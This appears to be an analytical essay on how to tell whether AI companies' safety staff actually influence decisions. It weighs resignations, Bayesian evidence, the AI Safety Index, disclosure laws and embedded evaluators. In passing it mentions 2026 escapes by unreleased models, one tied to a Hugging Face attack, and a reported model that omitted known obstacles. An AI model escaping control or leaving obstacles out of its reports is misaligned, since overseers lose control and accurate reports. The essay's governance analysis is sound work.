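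Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they can't show what share of employees agree, because people who are alarmed have more reason to call a reporter than people who think things are going reasonably well. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also can't judge whether one runs a safety team or only heard about the tests secondhand. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, which is hard to reconcile with Samuel Marks's statement that concern at AI companies rises with seniority. Perhaps the executives are worried in general but underrate particular problems that staff see every day.

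OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. This is better evidence of a training delay than Anthropic had given before, but it comes from a spokesperson, who didn't say how long the delay lasted or who asked for it.

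People at both companies are discussing whether to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only internally. This would keep the models away from criminals, but also from customers and independent researchers, who find many of the problems in released models. It would not prevent an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted part of this, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the companies do this, outsiders will depend even more on employees who are willing to talk.

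### Choosing between them

Leaving quietly is the easiest option to undo. The person keeps her contacts and may be able to return, as Ball did, but outsiders learn nothing from the departure and the company only has to replace her. Outsiders can still learn something if somebody counts the quiet exits, as Kokotajlo did at OpenAI. The public would have learned more from the count if the people in it had given their reasons. People who leave quietly may also have achieved something in private that outsiders never hear about.

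A public resignation gives outsiders information and makes the next departure more damaging to the company. It seems to work best when the person criticizes something specific that the company can change. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms within days because they were hard to defend and easy to give up. Coxon reached far more people, but he asked for much more, and it is too early to say whether the attention will lead to legislation. Judging public resignation by these cases alone would overrate it, because they are the ones people noticed, and other researchers may have published letters that hardly anybody read.

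Public critics are also useful for only a short time. The companies release new models every few months, so within a year a former employee's knowledge of safeguards and test results is largely out of date. She can still describe how the leadership behaved, but the company can answer that things have changed since she left.

Moving to an outside evaluator partly solves this. Benton can keep studying new models, and he can publish judgements that an employee might have to clear with a manager. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for much more capable AI, left in October 2024 for similar reasons, saying he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. But an evaluator sees only what a company agrees to show, and needs people inside who will explain it. If OpenAI's staff become nervous about talking to METR, Benton's new job will be harder and his move less valuable.

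Hubinger and Marks dissented in public and stayed. They kept their access and their teams, and they made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss. Anthropic doesn't appear to have punished them. That could mean it tolerates real dissent, or that their remarks did the company little harm, since its chief executive was calling for a slowdown in the same month. Other staff can't assume they would be equally safe, even if their leaders agree with them, because OpenAI's leaders said they agreed with the three people they had just dismissed.

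Safety staff who stay risk becoming the AI industry's George Balls, with their objections respected but not acted on. Unlike those who have left, they can still threaten to resign. The threat is stronger if several of them would leave together, and Bengio's appeal to safety-minded staff may have made that easier to believe. Coxon could be replaced on a pretraining team without much trouble, but it would be far more damaging for Anthropic to tell its new shareholders that its head of alignment science had resigned because the company still had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

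## Signs that separate the two outcomes

Anthropic's apparent tolerance of Evan Hubinger's public criticism doesn't help determine whether its safety staff are effective or co-opted, because one would expect it equally in either case. The same is true of much of what AI companies publish about safety.

80,000 Hours advises applicants to judge a company more by its big expenditures, corporate deals and other costly investments than by its statements or its employees' opinions. It thinks most employees who praise their company are honest, but they tend to work there because they believe in its decisions.

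### The test of a good sign

A good sign is common at companies where safety staff are effective, rare at companies that have co-opted them, and costly to fake. Bayes' rule shows how far a sign should change an observer's mind:

new odds = old odds × (share of effective cases with the sign / share of co-opted cases with the sign)

Suppose, as an invented example, that an observer thinks a company's safety staff are equally likely to be effective or co-opted. Suppose also that 40 percent of companies with effective staff have cancelled a release at real cost to themselves, compared with 10 percent of companies with co-opted staff. If the observer learns that this company has done so, the odds that its staff are effective rise from even to 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. If instead the observer learns only that the company has published a safety framework, and 95 percent of companies with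 effective staff and 90 percent of those with co-opted staff have published one, the chance rises from 50 percent to about 51.

The absence of a sign is also evidence. With the same numbers, 60 percent of the effective cases and 90 percent of the co-opted ones have never cancelled a release, so the lack of a cancellation lowers the chance that a case is effective to 40 percent. Not having a framework lowers it to 33 percent, because only 5 percent of the effective cases and 10 percent of the co-opted ones lack one. The absence of a framework is therefore more informative than its presence.

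How hard a sign is to fake matters because companies learn what outsiders look for. If journalists start praising cancellations, a company might announce that it has cancelled a model it never meant to sell. If this raises the share of co-opted cases with a cancellation from 10 to 30 percent, a cancellation favors the conclusion that safety staff are reducing harm by only 4 to 3. Few companies would give up a finished product just to look careful, but any company that wants a framework can spend some staff time writing one.

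The strength of several signs together depends on how independent they are. Three independent signs that each double the odds would raise even odds to 8 to 1. If all three appeared because one regulator demanded them, they would be hardly more informative than one.

Nobody has a list of companies sorted by whether their safety staff are effective or co-opted, so any estimate of the real percentages is a guess. The two groups can also overlap, since a safety team can reduce harm and give its employer undeserved credit at the same time. These signs mostly help show whether the staff change what the company does. To judge whether the company deserves its credit, an observer would also have to compare its conduct with its reputation.

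### Eight signs

A company whose safety staff had no influence would find each sign in the table hard, but not impossible, to fake.

| Sign | What to look for | How a company could fake it | Earlier finding that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly decisions changed by safety findings | A dated objection from safety staff, followed by a delay or safeguard that cost sales | Credit the staff with a cancellation it wanted for other reasons | OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra after tests pointed to a threshold it had set in advance |
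| Decision rights in writing | A named person, independent of the product side, who can block a release or internal use | Give the right to an executive who also wants the launch | Banks with stronger, higher-ranking risk officers had lower tail risk |
| Promised resources delivered | An amount, a deadline and a count by someone outside the company | Promise a share without saying how to calculate it | OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never came close to its promised computing power |
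| Unfavourable results published | Results that could hurt a product still on sale | Publish small flaws and leave out the worst tests | Drug trials with bad results were less likely to reach print |
| Outside evaluators whom the company cannot silence | Evaluators who publish without permission and keep their access after a harsh report | Hire a friendly evaluator or narrow the questions | False reports fell by about 80 percent in Gujarat when plants no longer chose and paid their auditors |
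| Commitments kept when they bind | A promise the company kept when breaking it would have paid | Rewrite the promise before anyone can test it | American factories kept promises to police themselves more often under close inspection |
| Departures and where people go | Departure rates for safety staff and others, with reasons and destinations | Pay people to leave quietly | OpenAI's exit agreements hid criticism until 2024 |
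| Freedom to criticize the employer | Staff who attacked a specific decision and kept their jobs and access | Tolerate only criticism of the whole industry | OpenAI staff reported fear after three colleagues lost their jobs |

Departures are the hardest of these signs to interpret. If 20 percent of a company's safety staff leave in a year, that could mean they have lost faith in it, but not if 20 percent of its other engineers leave too. Knowing where people go next helps a little. A researcher who moves to a rival's safety team has probably lost confidence in the employer but not in doing safety work inside AI companies. One who moves to an outside evaluator may have lost confidence in both. Someone who retires at 30 may have left only because they could afford to stop working.

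### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest public attempt to collect evidence of this kind. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For the latest edition, published in July, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mostly on public documents and news reports, and also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

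Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. They graded only the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). All three did worst on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in that area, and Google DeepMind got a D.

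The index also includes a sign that fails the test, the quality of a company's written whistleblowing policy. The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points of good practice. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Meta's policy scored not far below the others, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a memoir about Meta and faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The experts marked Meta down for this. All four companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work.

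The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and that its method may undervalue safety culture. It doesn't try to assess how well companies protect their models' weights, because they rarely disclose enough. Its scores therefore leave out much of what good safety staff would improve. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

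EleutherAI, a research group, criticized a different scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for giving too much weight to things companies can easily fix on paper. EleutherAI had an interest in the matter because it releases open models, and it also argued that the scorecard was biased against them. Its complaint still applies to parts of the safety index, which gives companies credit for signing voluntary commitments and for filling in the institute's own survey. Neither requires them to change how they build a model.

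The choice of experts may also affect the grades. The institute picked the panel, which includes the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. A strict panel would lower every company's grade but should have less effect on the ranking.

The index's more basic limitation for judging safety staff is that its experts grade a company's practices regardless of the reasons for them. A company could earn a good grade because its safety team won an argument, because its founders were cautious from the start, or because California required a document.

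The index is more useful for comparing years, because the institute kept 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as evidence that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

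At about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option to slow or pause AI development. According to the institute, the endorsements apply only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify. No company offered to go first. Endorsing a pause on these terms requires almost no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of how much influence the safety staff have.

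### The record at three companies

This table applies the eight signs to public evidence available in early December 2026.

| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly decisions | Slowed GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Kept Claude Mythos from the public; reports delaying one model's pretraining | No public evidence |
| Decision rights | Leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; safety team has no veto | Unclear who can halt a model |
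| Promised resources | Reportedly missed its computing pledge; its foundation's $1 billion pledge runs to March 2027 | No public figures | No public figures |
| Unfavourable results | Reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to omit known obstacles | Disclosed lapses in following its own policy | Gives slightly less detail than its rivals, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Outside evaluators | METR has published findings; work done before a release needs OpenAI's approval | METR published a harsh review | Writes its own summaries of evaluators' findings |
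| Commitments | May adjust its requirements if competitors lower theirs | Dropped its general promise before anyone could test it | Effectively dropped its pause commitments, according to one expert on the panel |
| Departures | Nearly half of its long-term safety staff had left by August 2024, by one former employee's estimate; no current rate | Joe Benton went to METR; no departure rate | No public evidence |
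| Public criticism | Dismissed three safety staff in autumn 2026, for disputed reasons | Two senior critics kept their jobs | An engineer says Google fired him for protesting against military work; Google disputes this |

The table has the most gaps for Google DeepMind. It lists no cancelled model, but the company may never have built one bad enough to cancel, or may have cancelled one without telling anyone. The gap about who can halt a model is more informative. A company that had given this power to someone outside its executive leadership could say so in one sentence and would look better for it, so the most likely explanation is that nobody outside the leadership has it.

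Of the three companies, OpenAI has the best-documented costly decisions, but it also has some of the worst entries elsewhere in the table. This may partly be because journalists and former employees have watched it more closely than its rivals. It has also had more serious incidents, and so more chances to react to them.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed to investing at least $1 billion within 12 months, with a core focus on AI resilience, which includes independent testing and safety research. This pledge is easier to check than OpenAI's earlier promise of computing power because it has a fixed sum and a deadline. But the money comes from a larger fund that also covers health and curing disease, so the foundation could spend the full $1 billion and put little of it into safety. None of it has to go to OpenAI's own safety staff.

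In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said outside evaluators can publish freely about tests they run on a model after its release. A confidentiality agreement covers anything they learned before then, and they need OpenAI's approval to publish it. METR published under these terms and reported that OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions. Google DeepMind said it publishes short summaries of evaluators' findings and has the final say on the content. It pays evaluators for their time and says the payment doesn't depend on what they conclude. That probably rules out direct financial pressure, but evaluators who hope to be hired again still have a reason to soften their findings.

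OpenAI also disclosed that outside evaluators had finished their tests only after many of its employees were already using the model. The 2026 escapes involved unreleased models, so evaluators who finish this late can't prevent that kind of harm, even if they can publish freely.

### Disclosure laws

Some of these signs are becoming legal requirements. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

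*Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* recounts how legislators in California and then in New York weakened these bills by replacing mandatory safety duties with transparency requirements. New York kept penalties of up to $3 million, but the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one fine would take less than 0.6 percent of a developer's revenue for the year. The publicity would probably hurt the developer more than the fine.

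Once every large developer must publish a framework, observers can't judge the safety staff by whether a company has one. The contents become more informative, because California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a company can still describe its decision process accurately without mentioning that its leaders overruled the safety team five times last year, and the law doesn't require it to publish how often this happens.

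Incident reports also need careful reading, because a company that detects fewer of its incidents will report fewer. Suppose one company has 10 serious incidents and detects 8, while another has 20 and detects 5. If both report everything they detect, the company with twice as many incidents looks safer. Regulators could correct for this by taking incidents that outsiders discovered, such as a break-in that the victim noticed, and checking how many the company had already reported. Benton also wants stricter reporting of near-misses. These are presumably more common than disasters, so a regulator could see a pattern sooner.

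The safety index cautioned that these laws will matter only if officials enforce them rigorously and don't treat them as a formality. American judges often failed to apply that rigor to employers' grievance procedures.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

The United States government has asked for commitments that could soon make two more signs useless. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By the end of January they are supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

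If all six companies comply, having an auditor or a monitoring team won't distinguish them. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the audits themselves, so a company could hire an auditor on December 30 and receive the first report in 2028. More useful signs are who chose and pays the auditor, whether it can see models that only employees use, and whether it can publish an unfavourable conclusion.

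A stronger arrangement would have outsiders work inside the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organizations instead.

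An embedded evaluator could collect evidence that is now almost impossible to get. She could read the safety team's recommendation when it goes to the leadership, before anyone knows how the decision will turn out, and then record what the leadership did. After ten decisions, she could report, for example, that the safety team had objected to four releases and the company had delayed three of them. An outsider who hears only about one famous cancellation can't tell how often the leadership acts on the team's objections. The evaluator's presence might also help the safety staff, because executives would know that somebody outside the company had seen the objection.

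The company might co-opt the evaluator too. She would eat lunch with its engineers, depend on them to explain their systems, and perhaps hope to work there for several times her government salary. Bank regulators already station examiners inside large banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. Rotating evaluators between companies would make co-option less likely, as would barring them from jobs at companies they had recently evaluated. Both measures would have drawbacks. An evaluator who moves every six months, for example, is always learning a new system.

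The SAFE AI Act is unlikely to provide this evidence soon. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Until then, a company that wanted to show its safety staff had influence could invite evaluators in and let them publish a count of objections and outcomes. OpenAI has said it agrees with embedding outside auditors, so whether it does so, and on what terms, will be informative.

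### What employees can check for themselves

A safety researcher sees much more than an outsider, but she is a poor judge of her own influence. The advisers in the bias experiments badly underestimated how much their role had affected them, and she probably would too. She should therefore rely on facts with dates attached and let someone outside the company look at them.

A safety employee can start with the last time her work changed a decision. The change counts if she can name what the company planned to do before it saw her work and what it did afterward. Suppose she wrote ten reports last year. Managers thanked her for eight of them, but only one counts, because it led the company to restrict a tool it was about to give its models. She could also ask the manager who made that decision what persuaded him, because he may remember a customer's complaint instead of her report.

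How long she can go without affecting a decision before she should worry depends on the job. A security engineer should be able to name something the company fixed last month. A researcher working out how to oversee much more capable models might reasonably go a year or more without affecting any decision, so she learns less from this check.

The concerns she has stopped raising are harder to notice because she may have stopped thinking about them too, so a written list helps. Suppose she writes down 12 concerns in January and reviews them in July. The company has dealt with four, and she has learned that three were mistaken. She still believes the other five but no longer mentions them. Dropping them because other problems were more urgent is ordinary prioritizing. But if she dropped them because her manager looked tired whenever she brought them up, she is adapting to the company and may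 already be in the effectiveness trap.

She could compare lists with colleagues she trusts. If six people have all stopped raising the same concern, each may think nobody else shares it.

### Conditions for leaving

Someone considering a safety job can also write down, before she starts, what would make her leave. This helps only if another person could verify that the condition has been met. "I will leave if the company stops caring about safety" is nearly useless, since she can always find some evidence that it still cares. A better condition is "I will leave within three months if the company releases a model without the safeguards its framework required on the day I joined."

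Even a precise condition for leaving tends to weaken over time, partly because people compare each change with the last one they accepted. Suppose a safety researcher decides to leave if the testing period before a major launch drops well below the current 28 days. She accepts a 15 percent cut, to 24 days, for the next launch. By the fourth launch, after three more 15 percent cuts, her team has about 15 days. The testing period has nearly halved, although she never accepted a large cut. If she had written "fewer than 21 days", she would have had to decide whether to leave at the second launch, when the period fell to about 20.

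A staff member's condition for leaving may also be met just when leaving feels most irresponsible. If the company is about to release a dangerous model, it badly needs someone to argue against the release. She may have written the condition for exactly this situation, but when she is in it, it looks like an exception.

Pay and unvested shares already make it hard to leave, and while she waits, the outside jobs she was counting on may become harder to get than she expected when she wrote the condition. 80,000 Hours notes that governments and outside evaluators might worry about a candidate's history at an AI company, especially if she still holds its shares.

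Her opinions may also shift. People who spoke to 80,000 Hours warned that staff can change their minds just because of the people around them. After two years among colleagues who believe in the company, she may reread her old condition and think she was naive to write it. She could be right, because she knows far more about the models now and some of her early fears may have been mistaken. But she would probably feel the same way if she had only got used to the place.

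The company can also change the rule that her condition depends on. Anthropic loosened a security standard eight days before it released the first model the standard applied to. An employee who had planned to leave if the company broke its framework would have had no reason to go, because the company was complying with the revised version. Her condition should therefore refer to the framework as it stood when she joined, and she should keep a copy.

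No precaution guarantees that a safety employee will keep to her condition for resigning, but a few should help. She can give the condition to a friend outside the industry and ask the friend to bring it up every six months. She can also commit to leaving once the event happens unless she persuades that friend she should stay. She would find it much easier to put off resigning than to explain to someone with no shares in the company why resigning no longer makes sense.

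She should still be able to revise the condition, provided she does it when the condition is far from being met and writes down her reasons. If she revises it the week the company meets it, she can't reliably tell whether she has learned something or is making excuses. Outsiders have the same difficulty judging a company that changes its framework shortly before a launch.

She might also tell her manager what would make her leave. This makes the threat more believable, which gives her more influence while she is still there. But a manager who knows her exact limit can give her the minimum that keeps her. If she would leave over fewer than 21 days of testing, her team may never get more than 21. This does no harm if 21 days is enough to do the tests properly, but if she chose the number because it sounded reasonable, the company may allow 21 days when it would otherwise have allowed 28.
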